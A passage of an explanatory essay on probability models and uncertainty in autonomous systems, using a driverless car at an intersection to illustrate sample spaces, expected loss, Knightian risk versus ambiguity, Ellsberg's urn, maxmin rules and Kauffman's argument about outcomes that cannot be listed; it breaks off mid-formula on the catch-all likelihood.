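# Unknown Outcomes and Rare Situations in Autonomous Systems

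## The probability model behind an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, without a person approving each one. The driverless car is a familiar example. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a research workshop, describes others, including an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines and a robot that inspects a nuclear plant. Its framework for autonomy ranges from reacting to a sensor reading to self-sufficiency in a complex environment. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a yes-or-no test for road vehicles, under which a car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

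An autonomous system with nobody ready to step in depends on a probability model of what can happen next and how often. The model comes partly from the system's designers and partly from data. It can fail because an event is very rare or because the model leaves it out entirely.

A driverless car is approaching a green light at an intersection. A second car is coming from the left towards a red light, and the driverless car must go or wait.

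### The list of outcomes

Probability theory starts with the sample space, the set of all outcomes that a model allows. When an autonomous car predicts what the car on its left will do at a junction, the sample space might contain three outcomes: the other car stops at the line, stops late and partly in the junction, or drives through. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Probabilistic Systems Analysis and Applied Probability* (2013) require that no two outcomes can happen together and that the outcomes cover every case. The slides call choosing the right level of detail an "art". For example, splitting "drives through" by speed might help the autonomous car plan, but splitting it by the other car's colour would not.

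An event is any subset of the sample space. "The other car enters the junction" is an event made up of the last two outcomes. A probability distribution gives each event a number, following the rules in Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950; first published in German in 1933): no number is negative, the numbers of events that do not overlap add up, and the whole sample space gets exactly 1. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the other car stops with probability 0.97, stops late with probability 0.01 and drives through with probability 0.02. It then enters the junction with probability 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. The support of a distribution is the part of the sample space with positive probability, which here is all three outcomes.

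The axioms leave open which outcomes go on the list. Kolmogorov's advice for applying them is to include "all the variants which we regard a priori as possible", so the list records somebody's judgement before any data arrive. The listed outcomes share the full probability of 1, and an outcome missing from the list has no probability assigned to it, not even zero. Kolmogorov points out that an event with probability zero need not be impossible. A listed outcome with probability zero lies outside the support but inside the sample space, so an engineer who learns better can raise its probability without changing the list.

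### What training minimises

In a driverless car, a learning algorithm usually extracts such probabilities, explicitly or implicitly, from recordings; engineers rarely enter them by hand. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard setting, in which each recording pairs an input *x* (say, the camera images on the approach) with an outcome *y* (what the other car then did). Researchers usually assume that the pairs are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution *P*, called the training distribution. The data set is a finite sample from *P*, which nobody observes directly.

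A loss function ℓ puts a price on each mistake. If *h* is a rule that turns inputs into predictions, its expected loss is the price averaged over everything *P* can produce, with each case weighted by its probability:

$$R(h) = \int \ell(h(x), y)\, dP(x, y)$$

Textbooks call this quantity the "risk" of *h*; "expected loss" avoids a clash with the economists' use of that word.

The same arithmetic can be used to choose an action. Suppose going has a loss of 0 if the other car stops, 100 if it stops late and 1,000 if it drives through, and waiting has a loss of 5 whatever happens. The expected loss of going is 0.97 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 21. The expected loss of waiting is 5, so the car should wait.

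Since *P* is unknown, nobody can compute *R(h)*. Training puts in its place the average loss over the *N* recordings at hand,

$$R_{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

and searches some family of rules, such as neural networks of a given design, for one that makes this average small. The result can fall short in several ways even on well-behaved streets. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry, separate the errors by where they enter. The best rule in the family may still be far from the truth (approximation error). The recordings are only a sample, so the rule that does best on them may not be the best in the family (estimation error). The search may also halt at a rule that is not the best even on the recordings (optimisation error).

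A low average on the recordings is evidence of a low average on the road only if the inputs and outcomes that the car meets there also come from *P*. A difference between the training distribution and the distribution met in use is called distribution shift. The shift can be mild. For example, if a car trained in one city moves to another where drivers run red lights twice as often, the list of outcomes still applies and only the frequencies have changed.

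Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a coin to illustrate more extreme shifts. An observer can estimate the coin's bias from a run of tosses and put an interval around the estimate. That interval loses its meaning if somebody may swap the coin between tosses. If a new rule makes "invalid" a possible result, heads and tails no longer cover every outcome. They write that once such changes are possible, assessing the uncertainty becomes as hard as making the prediction, and perhaps impossible.

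### Three situations at one intersection

The list and the frequencies can fail separately, and the go-or-wait sum shows what the car loses in each case.

| Situation | Outcomes | Frequencies | Result of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of camera footage show how drivers behave at this red light | Known | Known | Going costs 21, waiting 5: wait |
| The signals went live yesterday and nobody has counted | Known | Unknown; driving through lies somewhere between 0.001 and 0.02 | Going costs between 2 and 21, waiting 5: no answer yet |
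| A lorry hauls a whole house into the junction and stops while a crew lifts the overhead cables | Not on the list | None exists | The sum has no term for what is happening |

Decision theorists call the first row risk and the second ambiguity, terms based partly on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. The third row is deep uncertainty in the narrow sense.

In the second row, the right action changes when the probability that a driver goes through the red light passes 0.004. Counting how many drivers do so would narrow the range and eventually show which action is right, unless the true probability is very close to 0.004. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) deals with models of this kind, in which the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are known only to lie in a set, and sampling the system shrinks that set.

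Counting drivers does not help with the third row, where the outcome is missing from the car's list, even if someone else has listed it. The software can still produce a result when the house arrives, because it calculates over whatever list it has. A classifier with a category for buildings but none for moving buildings may well classify the house as scenery. The penalty of 5 for waiting is also wrong, because it was based on the junction clearing in seconds.

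The car also can't rely on a low confidence score as a warning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test pictures that an image classifier got wrong with stated certainties of about 83% and 88%. The pictures came from a standard benchmark, so they are evidence of confident error in general rather than with unlisted objects, but they give little reason to expect better results with those objects.

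In the third row, the missing entry is among the outcomes, not in the camera's input. An image is a grid of numbers, and the input space contains every such grid, including a picture of a house on a lorry. That picture probably lies outside the support of the training distribution, or in a region with so few recordings that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

### Randomness, ignorance and the missing entry

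Writers on machine learning usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more information could in principle remove. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on driving, gives examples that fit the intersection. If a parked van hides part of the crossing, uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is behind the van is epistemic, because there is one true answer and the car lacks it. Uncertainty about whether the approaching driver will brake is aleatoric, because several futures are possible.

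*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty helpful but not crucial, because probability theory can combine both into one estimate of risk. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both have a probability of one half for heads, once the calculation averages over all possible biases. A car that must act immediately can use only that probability. But a car can often delay its choice, and then it matters whether more information could reduce the uncertainty. Creeping forward to see around the van is worth the time because the car may learn what is there, though a better view won't tell it what the approaching driver will do.

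The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can find structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. To a car that measures only position and speed, a driver who is about to stop and one who is about to run the light may look the same, so the car's model has to treat the difference as chance. If the car also has a camera sharp enough to show that the driver is looking at a phone, the model can learn to predict some of that difference. However, the richer model needs more data to fit, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe of extra features in general.

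Researchers also use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" loosely, applying them to many more than two concepts, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). *Position* (2025), a position paper, gives a case in which definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. In the intersection example, suppose that only two models remain consistent with the data, one certain that the other car will stop and one certain that it will not. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models remaining.

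Under these definitions, neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty means that the list of outcomes is incomplete. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread over outcomes already on the list, with their probabilities of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02. Epistemic uncertainty, as the standard methods measure it, is uncertainty about which rule, or which distribution over that same list, is correct. A car with ten million recordings of red-light behaviour can have a very precise estimate of the 0.02 and still have no entry for the house. A missing outcome is also a lack of knowledge in the everyday sense, so it can be called epistemic, but the usual measurements do not detect it.

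For this reason some engineers add a third kind. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), of the car-parts maker Bosch, call it ontological uncertainty and illustrate it with a universe of two planets. An observer records where the planets appear and builds a table of probabilities. Uncertainty about where a planet will be at a given moment is aleatoric. The gap between the recorded frequencies and the true ones is epistemic, and it closes as the observer collects more data. Then a third planet disturbs the orbits, and both the table and the equations of motion are wrong because neither included it. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they say epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness.

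*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) argues that what a model leaves out does not widen its error bars, because it does not appear in the model. The paper presents no experiment, and its author says that a language model generated the prose, but the central point doesn't need an experiment, because an interval computed inside a model can range only over what the model contains. An omission can still be noticed once it affects the predictions. In the planets example, nothing in the model reveals the third planet before it arrives, but afterwards the predictions start to go wrong, and an observer who is checking them can notice.

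A designer can also meet the requirement to cover every case by adding "anything else" to any list. But this entry does not specify how bad the consequences of going or waiting would be when "anything else" happens.

### How rare, and whether there was a place for it

A popular grid classifies the same uncertainties by whether people are aware of them. Donald Rumsfeld made it famous in 2002, when he was US defence secretary, and repeats it in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*. He distinguishes "known knowns", "known unknowns" (things people know they do not know) and "unknown unknowns" (things they do not know they do not know). Gansch and Adee match the known unknowns to epistemic uncertainty and the unknown unknowns to ontological uncertainty. However, something unknown to one person may be known to another, as the house was to the removal firm.

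The grid leaves out frequency, which is separate from whether the model includes a situation. An ambulance crossing against the red light is rare, but any designer can list it and assign it a probability. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* names regional road markings as a hard case for autonomous driving. These may be painted at every junction in a town and still match no category in a car trained elsewhere. The house is both rare and missing from the model. The word "tail", which some writers use for rare cases and others for extreme ones, describes only how a distribution spreads probability over the outcomes it already contains.

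Accounts of real failures often give only one explanation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite one that attributed a fatal crash, the first after 130 million miles of testing, to extremely rare circumstances. That may be right, but it doesn't establish whether the car's software had any category for what lay ahead. If it did, more recordings of the same kind might have helped. Otherwise, somebody had to add the category before recordings could count towards it.

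## Risk, ambiguity and whether every uncertainty has a probability

The driverless car could not calculate whether to enter the intersection where the signals went live yesterday, because nobody had counted how often drivers run the red light there. If the car's designers could always settle on one probability, the car could do the calculation, and ambiguity would just be risk with poor data. Economists and philosophers have argued since 1921 over whether every uncertainty has a probability.

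### Knight on which cases can be grouped

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why firms earn profits, and his answer depends on which hazards a firm can measure. He describes three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is calculation, which is enough for a perfect die. The second is counting past cases, as insurers do with building fires because nobody can calculate the risk from first principles. The third is estimating by judgement, when there is no valid basis for grouping the case with others.

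Grouping matters because losses in a large group are steady. Some bottles burst in every champagne cellar, but a producer who knows the proportion can treat the breakage as a fixed cost, like labour. Insurance does the same for building owners by pooling their losses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can estimate how the extension will turn out, and even how far to trust that estimate, but there are too few similar decisions to tabulate. Knight calls the measurable kind "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty", and he traces profit to uncertainty because nobody can insure against it.

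Knight did not think the boundary was sharp. Nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone can form a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough, but a loose class can mislead. Knight cites a comparison in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. This did not show that the Philippines was a healthier place, because the general population includes people of every age and occupation. Similarly, a count of red-light running at every junction in a country gives a number for the new junction, but that number is reliable only to the extent that the new junction resembles the others.

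Knight also concedes that when a person faces a single case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person turns the estimate into odds and acts on them. Later accounts often leave this out. His distinction is mainly about whether losses average out over many cases. The claim that people choose differently when they don't know the odds came later, from Ellsberg.

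### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) treated a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, which determines how strongly a rational person with that evidence should believe the conclusion. In his view, some of these probabilities have numerical values, others can only be ranked as larger or smaller, and some pairs cannot be ranked at all.

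Keynes gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. The evidence conflicts, and he argues that rain may then be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely. He compares probability with similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles one in blue morocco in material and one in red calfskin in colour, and there may be no answer to which resemblance is greater.

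Keynes argues that an insurance premium shows only that the underwriter thinks the probability of the event is lower than the price, so the willingness of underwriters at Lloyd's of London to insure almost anything doesn't mean they have a probability for everything. In August 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60 per cent to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidential election, 30 per cent against Taft and 20 per cent against Roosevelt. These add up to 110 per cent, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three was sure of a 10 per cent profit, however arbitrary each figure was.

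Keynes also shows how people can get a number by ignoring evidence. In a newspaper's beauty competition, readers' votes chose 50 finalists, and a judge was to pick 12 winners from them. One finalist sued because the organiser had not given her a fair opportunity to attend the selection. An appeal judge put the average chance at about one in four. But the plaintiff had come top in her district, which improved her chances by an unknown amount, and the competition judge's personal taste also mattered. The court could apply the average only by ignoring both facts. Keynes thought this was reasonable as rough justice, but he did not think it measured her actual probability of winning.

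Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, considers these non-numerical probabilities the *Treatise*'s most enduring contribution to decision theory. But in 1921, neither Keynes nor Knight had a test that could show that someone was acting without a probability.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball at random. In the table, *b* is the number of black balls, which could be anything from 0 to 60.

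| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 30 | 30 |
| II | Black | *b* | 0 |
| III | Red or yellow | 90 − *b* | 30 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 60 | 60 |

People choose between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV. They very commonly prefer both I to II and IV to III. Both preferred bets have a known number of winning balls.

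Suppose that a person with this pattern has a probability for each colour, $p_R$, $p_B$ and $p_Y$, and prefers whichever bet is likelier to win. Preferring I to II means that

$$p_R > p_B.$$

Preferring IV to III means that

$$p_B + p_Y > p_R + p_Y.$$

Subtracting $p_Y$ from both sides gives $p_B > p_R$, which contradicts the first line, so no probabilities fit both choices. A dislike of gambling cannot explain the pattern either. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so anyone who maximises expected utility (the average value of the results, weighted by their probabilities) must choose the bet with the greater chance of winning.

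Ellsberg also tried two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people preferred to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. Knight had used almost the same example and predicted that a person who did not know the ratio would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

Ellsberg's evidence came from hypothetical questions he put to people he knew, many of them leading economists and statisticians, rather than from a controlled experiment. Some, including Paul Samuelson, kept to a single probability. Others broke the rules and still wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over. Later work has supported the general finding, and *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes aversion to ambiguity as ubiquitous in the real world. Defenders of a single probability argue that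 choosing this way is a mistake, even if it is common.

### The case for a single probability

Their argument began with Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher who did not believe in Keynes's logical relations. In an early reply, Ramsey (1922) argued that a probability might have a number even if nobody was a good enough reasoner to find it. Keynes had considered a similar idea in his book. He accepted that people can reason badly from their evidence, but pointed out that more evidence produces a new probability and does not reveal the old one.

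Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, went further and said that he could not perceive these relations at all. Nobody claims to know what probability "this is red" gives to "that is blue", although such a simple pair ought to be the easiest case. He proposed to measure the strength of people's beliefs instead. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, and Leonard Savage, an American statistician, developed this approach into a theory of rational choice. The argument has four premises:

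1. The strength of a belief shows in the choices a person would make, especially between bets.
2. A person can compare any two bets, and the comparisons do not run in circles.
3. A rational person's choices are coherent, which means that they fit together in ways set out below.
4. All this applies to every uncertain event.

It follows that a rational person acts as if every event had a probability. Milton Friedman drew this conclusion in his textbook *Price Theory*, following Savage and rejecting Knight's distinction.

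The Lloyd's figures show what coherence means for bets. Suppose a person believes to degrees 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 that each of the three candidates will win, and will pay that fraction of $100 for a ticket worth $100 if the candidate wins. The three tickets cost $110 in total, and only one can pay out, so the person loses at least $10 whoever wins. De Finetti showed that a person avoids every such guaranteed loss only if the prices obey the rules of probability.

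Savage started from preferences between acts instead of money prices. He imposed several conditions on these preferences, including the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two bets must not depend on any outcome for which both pay the same. In Ellsberg's urn, a yellow ball pays nothing under both I and II, and $100 under both III and IV. Without the yellow balls, I and III are the same bet, and so are II and IV. Anyone who prefers I to II should therefore prefer III to IV, so the common choice of I and IV breaks the principle.

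### Testing the premises

A single choice reveals very little about a person's beliefs. Ellsberg notes that someone who doesn't mind whether they bet on heads or tails may think the two equally likely, or may be comparing only the worst results, which are the same for both bets. An observer has to see a pattern of choices to tell the difference. Ramsey expected the measured strength of a belief to depend partly on how it was measured, as a time interval does in Einstein's physics. The premise that choices reveal beliefs therefore offers a way to look for a probability, but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

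**One assumption is that people can compare any two bets.** Somebody at the door with an umbrella has to take it or leave it, so they always make some choice. But Keynes would say that the choice may be arbitrary, and an arbitrary choice is poor evidence of a belief. De Finetti's argument also gives a single probability only if people must buy and sell at the same price. An underwriter who collects 110 and pays out 100 makes a profit because they only sell at those prices, while someone who buys all the tickets loses money. Similarly, a person might pay up to $20 for bet II and demand at least $45 to sell it. If their prices for yellow are the same, trading in both colours doesn't expose them to a certain loss, and we can't infer a single probability between 0.20 and 0.45 from their prices.

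**Rational choices obey the sure-thing principle.** This is harder to reject. Savage reasons that if a person would not prefer IV to III after learning that the ball was yellow, nor after learning that it was not, the person should not prefer it before learning either. Ellsberg answers that people who choose I and IV are not throwing money away in any obvious sense, since neither bet they reject is better for every ball that could be drawn. He found no clear reason to think they would do worse in the long run. He also reported that Savage's own choices broke the principle when Ellsberg last tested him, but a principle can be right even if its author doesn't always follow it. The disadvantage of breaking it is clearer when information arrives in stages, as the next part shows.

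**Savage's theory does not cover every event.** It starts with a list of states, each describing one way the world could turn out, and each act a person could choose has a result in every state. Savage recognised that nobody could draw up such a list for a whole life and choose one plan for all of it, so he restricted the theory to "small worlds", simplified decision problems in which the states are already given. At the intersection, a small world might contain the three things the other driver could do. Coherence can then fix how the car divides its belief among those three, but it cannot show that a fourth is missing. Friedman's conclusion about every conceivable event goes well beyond what Savage's small worlds support, and even that conclusion does not cover an event nobody has conceived of.

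### Sets of probabilities and the maxmin rule

A person who rejects a single probability can use a set of probabilities instead. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of red is exactly 1/3, and the chance of black could be any number *q* from 0 to 2/3, which leaves 2/3 − *q* for yellow. Engineers call such a set an ambiguity set.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing with a set of this kind. Their rule, called maxmin expected utility, values each act *f* by its lowest expected utility over all the distributions *P* in the set *C*:

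$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_{s} P(s)\, u(f(s))$$

Here *s* runs over the listed outcomes, and *u* is the utility of what the act produces in each. The chooser takes the act with the highest *V*.

If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, each bet's value is its lowest possible chance of winning:

- Bet I is worth 1/3, and bet II is worth 0, because there may be no black balls.
- Bet III is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls, and bet IV is worth 2/3.

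The rule therefore picks I over II and IV over III, which is the common pattern. No single distribution has to explain both choices, because the worst case for bet II is an urn with no black balls, while the worst case for bet III is an urn with 60 black balls.

With all possible mixtures in the set, however, the rule is extremely cautious. If 29 of the red balls were removed, a chooser following it would still bet on the one remaining red ball rather than on black, even though as many as 60 balls might be black. Ellsberg found that many people kept betting on red after he took away one red ball but switched once the odds became bad enough. The rule matches this behavior more closely when the set is smaller. If the chooser considers only mixtures with 20 to 40 black balls, they switch to black when fewer than 20 red balls remain.

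Ellsberg had proposed a rule that shrinks the set according to confidence. It values each act at

$$\rho \times \text{(best estimate)} + (1 - \rho) \times \text{(worst case)},$$

where ρ is the chooser's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose the best estimate is 30 black balls. With ρ at 1/4, bet II counts as 7.5 winning balls and bet III as 37.5, so bets I and IV are well ahead at 30 and 60. If a sample from the urn raises ρ to 3/4, the figures become 22.5 and 52.5. The preferences are the same but weaker, and at full confidence they disappear. The results are the same as those of maxmin with a range of 7.5 to 52.5 black balls in the first case and 22.5 to 37.5 in the second.

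The main drawback of maxmin appears when the chooser learns something before the bet is settled. Suppose a person using the full set holds bet IV and then hears that the ball is not yellow. Bet IV now wins only on black, which has a worst-case chance of 0, while bet III wins only on red, which has a worst-case chance of 1/3. The person will therefore pay to swap bet IV for bet III, even though they chose bet IV under the same rule a moment earlier. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won, so neither piece of news could have made bet IV preferable. An autonomous system that recalculates after every sensor reading could reverse its decisions in the same way, unless its designers make it commit to a plan or change how it updates the set.

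Under maxmin, the car should wait at the new signals, because the worst expected loss from going is 21 and the loss from waiting is 5. Other rules for acting on incomplete probabilities may give a different answer.

Maxmin doesn't help when the lorry carrying a house enters the junction. Every distribution in the set covers the same three outcomes, so none of them gives the house any probability, however wide the set is. The designers could add an "anything else" outcome with a range of probabilities, but they would still have to choose utilities for going and for waiting when it happens. If they give both the worst utility they can think of, the new outcome cannot favour either action. If they give going a worse utility than waiting, they are already judging what the unknown event will be like.

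### What people mean by "Knightian uncertainty"

Machine-learning papers use "Knightian uncertainty" in at least two ways. Some use it as another name for epistemic uncertainty, while others reserve it for outcomes that nobody could anticipate. A claim that a system "handles Knightian uncertainty" could therefore mean that it keeps a range of probabilities for known outcomes, or that it can handle outcomes missing from its list of possibilities.

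Neither use quite matches Knight's. A coin of unknown bias is a standard example of epistemic uncertainty, but Knight would call it a measurable risk, because anyone can estimate the bias by tossing the coin many times. Knight's manufacturer cannot find many similar factory extensions to compare, though he may be able to name every result that matters, such as whether the extra goods sell. Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for the quality of the information behind a probability, including how much there is, how reliable it is and how far its sources agree. On that definition, a car trained on two huge data sets still faces ambiguity if they disagree about how often drivers run red lights.

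Knight briefly mentions events that nobody expects. After listing five ways people differ in dealing with uncertainty, he says he should perhaps add a sixth factor, "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

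## Outcomes that cannot be listed in advance

Knight wrote a single sentence about events that nobody expects. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman built an argument around them, concluding that some processes have no known sample space, so nobody can assign probabilities to their outcomes.

### Kauffman's argument

*Towards a Post Reductionist Science* (Kauffman, 2009) starts with how old organs evolve new uses. Some fish have a swim bladder, a sac of air and water that keeps them at a steady depth. Palaeontologists believe that it evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them. A biologist studying those lungs beforehand would have described them as organs for breathing and had no reason to list depth control among their possible future uses.

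Kauffman finds the same pattern in engineering. In a story he says is reportedly true, the engineers developing the tractor mounted a massive engine block on one chassis after another, and every chassis broke. Then an engineer noticed that the block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis.

His argument has four steps:

1. Existing things have many properties that are of no use now but could become useful in different surroundings.
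2. Nobody can list all the possible surroundings, or all the properties that might matter in them, so nobody can list all the new uses beforehand.
3. A probability measure needs a sample space, which means knowing what can happen.
4. Therefore nobody can give probabilities to the new uses that will appear.

Kauffman supports the third step with two examples. Before tossing a coin 10,000 times, a person can describe every possible sequence of heads and tails. If a treasure lies behind one of *N* doors and nothing indicates which one, Laplace's rule gives each door a chance of 1/*N*, but a person must know *N* to use the rule.

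The second step is harder to establish. Kauffman says he has asked thousands of people whether they could list every possible new use of human features alone, and all agreed that they could not. He admits that it isn't clear how to prove the claim, and that a theorem seems impossible for now. Their answers are good evidence that the task is very hard, but weaker evidence that nobody could ever do it. The difficulty is enough to create a problem for a driverless car, because its designers need a list before the car goes on the road. If they can't finish one by then, it makes little difference whether a more capable team could.

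The conclusion is too broad, though, because a sample space need not describe every case in detail. For example, "some new use appears this century" and "no new use appears this century" together cover every possibility, and a person can assign a probability to each. Under some conditions, statisticians can even estimate the total probability of everything not yet observed. The argument applies only to assigning a separate probability to each use that nobody has described. The difficulty of listing uses is also poor evidence for Kauffman's view that the human mind is not an algorithm, since people cannot complete the list either.

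Failing to imagine an outcome also differs from ruling it out. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde illustrate the difference with roulette in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. American wheels have a 00 pocket, which European wheels lack. Suppose a gambler at an American wheel has only heard of the European kind and so has never imagined 00. Another gambler knows both kinds but wrongly believes this wheel is European, and so has considered 00 and ruled it out. Kauffman's argument applies to the first gambler.

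### The wheel and the rowing boat

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King make a similar point about inventions in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Suppose someone had asked, before wheels existed, how likely it was that someone would invent the wheel. A listener would have needed to know what a wheel was to understand the question, and by then the invention would have been mostly complete. Describing the wheel is nearly the same as inventing it, so nobody could have put it on a list of future inventions.

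Most road hazards, unlike the wheel, can be described in advance without bringing them about. Any designer could have listed "a lorry carrying a house stops in the junction" years before it happened. Designers leave such hazards out because there are too many to list, and because nobody happens to think of a particular one.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, met this difficulty when he tried to express common sense as logical rules, and he called it the qualification problem. One such rule might be that a person with a rowing boat can cross a river. But the boat also needs unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks, and however many conditions a programmer adds, somebody can think of another. A rule that a driverless car may cross an empty junction on green has the same weakness. The road must also bear the car's weight, and there must be no police officer waving the car back and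 no fire hose lying across the lane.

In 1980 McCarthy published a remedy he called circumscription, which lets a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless the facts it has imply an obstacle. The program can then act without checking an endless list, but it assumes that any obstacle nobody described is absent. An engineer could instead replace the list with a failure rate, such as one failed crossing in 100,000 for whatever reason. This gives a usable probability without naming causes, but it won't help the car detect a failure that is about to happen.

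Kauffman connects his argument with AI's "frame problem", using the example of naming every use of a screwdriver. The term more often refers to the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. The qualification problem is closer to his point, because it concerns a list that people can always extend, that of the conditions an action needs to succeed.

### A camera with a finite number of images

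The best objection to Kauffman's second step is that everything that can reach a digital system is on a finite list. A one-megapixel camera records three colour values for each of its million pixels, and with 8 bits each value has 256 possible levels. An image is therefore a string of 3,000,000 numbers, and the number of possible images is

$$256^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{7{,}224{,}720}.$$

A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, so the number of possible hour-long videos is also finite. The same is true of recordings from any other digital sensor. Given unlimited time, a short program could print every possible video, including those of a house on a lorry and every other hazard the camera could record. A probability distribution over all possible next images would include whichever one came next.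 On this view, every input a car meets could be listed in advance, though some are very improbable.

The objection is right about inputs, and Kauffman accepts something similar about proteins. There are about 10<sup>260</sup> possible proteins 200 amino acids long, far more than the universe could have made in its lifetime, but chemists can make any one they choose. Even so, a list of proteins would leave out what each might do for an organism. Similarly, a complete list of images would leave out the categories, causal relations and consequences that a car needs to act.

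The car can't respond to each image separately, so its software has to group them into categories such as "the other car stops". Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025), in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, illustrate grouping with a pack of 52 cards. Sorting the pack into aces, face cards and cards from 2 to 10 gives probabilities of 4/52, 12/52 and 36/52. Someone else could sort the same cards by suit, and you can't tell from the list of cards alone which grouping a game needs.

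A finite set of images can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so all the groupings could in principle be listed. One of them separates buildings that block the road from buildings beside it, but nearly all the others are arbitrary. Picking out the useful one takes knowledge of roads and buildings that is not in the list.

A catalogue of video lacks causal relations because different situations can produce the same image. A shallow puddle and a deep hole full of water may match pixel for pixel, but only the hole will break an axle. The car must also predict how its own actions affect what happens next, for example whether the crew lifting the cables will wave it past if it waits. Even a perfect catalogue would not include this, because it would show the crew waving in some sequences and not in others, without connecting either to the car's decision to wait.

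Designers can miss a relation even when they have listed everything it connects. Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, draws up a table with objects in the rows, attributes in the columns and a cross wherever an object has an attribute. A discovery can add a row, a column or a cross in a cell that used to be blank. A car's designers might already have a row for "building" and a column for "travels along roads", with a blank where the two meet.

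Sinclair-Desgagné suggests searching the blanks systematically, since any new link between known objects and known attributes must be among them. This partly gets around Kauffman's second step, because designers can at least list the untried combinations of things they know about. But a table of 1,000 objects and 1,000 attributes has a million cells, and most of the blanks are blank for good reason. The search also can't identify objects or attributes missing from the table, and Sinclair-Desgagné leaves open whether it would be fruitful in practice.

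Some consequences may occur outside the camera's view. A car that drives over a fire hose could cut off the water to firefighters inside a burning building, while its camera records only a slight jolt. Every image before and after the jolt is on the finite list, but the loss depends on what happens in the building and how much people care about it, so somebody has to specify that loss.

Kauffman's argument therefore fails for the images a camera can record, but it is still persuasive for the events and losses in the go-or-wait calculation. Fiorillo and colleagues also warn against a related mistake, confusing the possibilities in a model with the full set of real possibilities, which they think nobody can know.

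### "Something else"

Designers can add an entry for whatever their list has missed, which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the "catch-all" in 1970. At the intersection, they might add a fourth outcome called "something else" and give it a probability of 0.01, taken from the other three. To use this entry, the car also needs a likelihood and a utility for it.

The probability is the easiest of these to obtain, but not by dividing belief equally among the listed outcomes. Fiorillo and colleagues point out that if a model distinguishes only *A* and not-*A*, equal division gives *A* a probability of one half, whatever *A* is. Designers who used this method could make "something else" less probable just by splitting the other outcomes into more entries.

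Experience is a better guide to when the list of outcomes may be incomplete. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe that people apparently learn to recognise when they are more likely to have overlooked something. A fleet operator could likewise record how often its cars met something outside the list, and might find that this happened more often near building sites than on motorways.

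A likelihood is the probability of some evidence if a given hypothesis is true, and Bayes's rule uses likelihoods to update beliefs. For evidence *E* and the catch-all *C*, it is

$$P(E \mid C) = \sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\, P(H_j \mid C),$$

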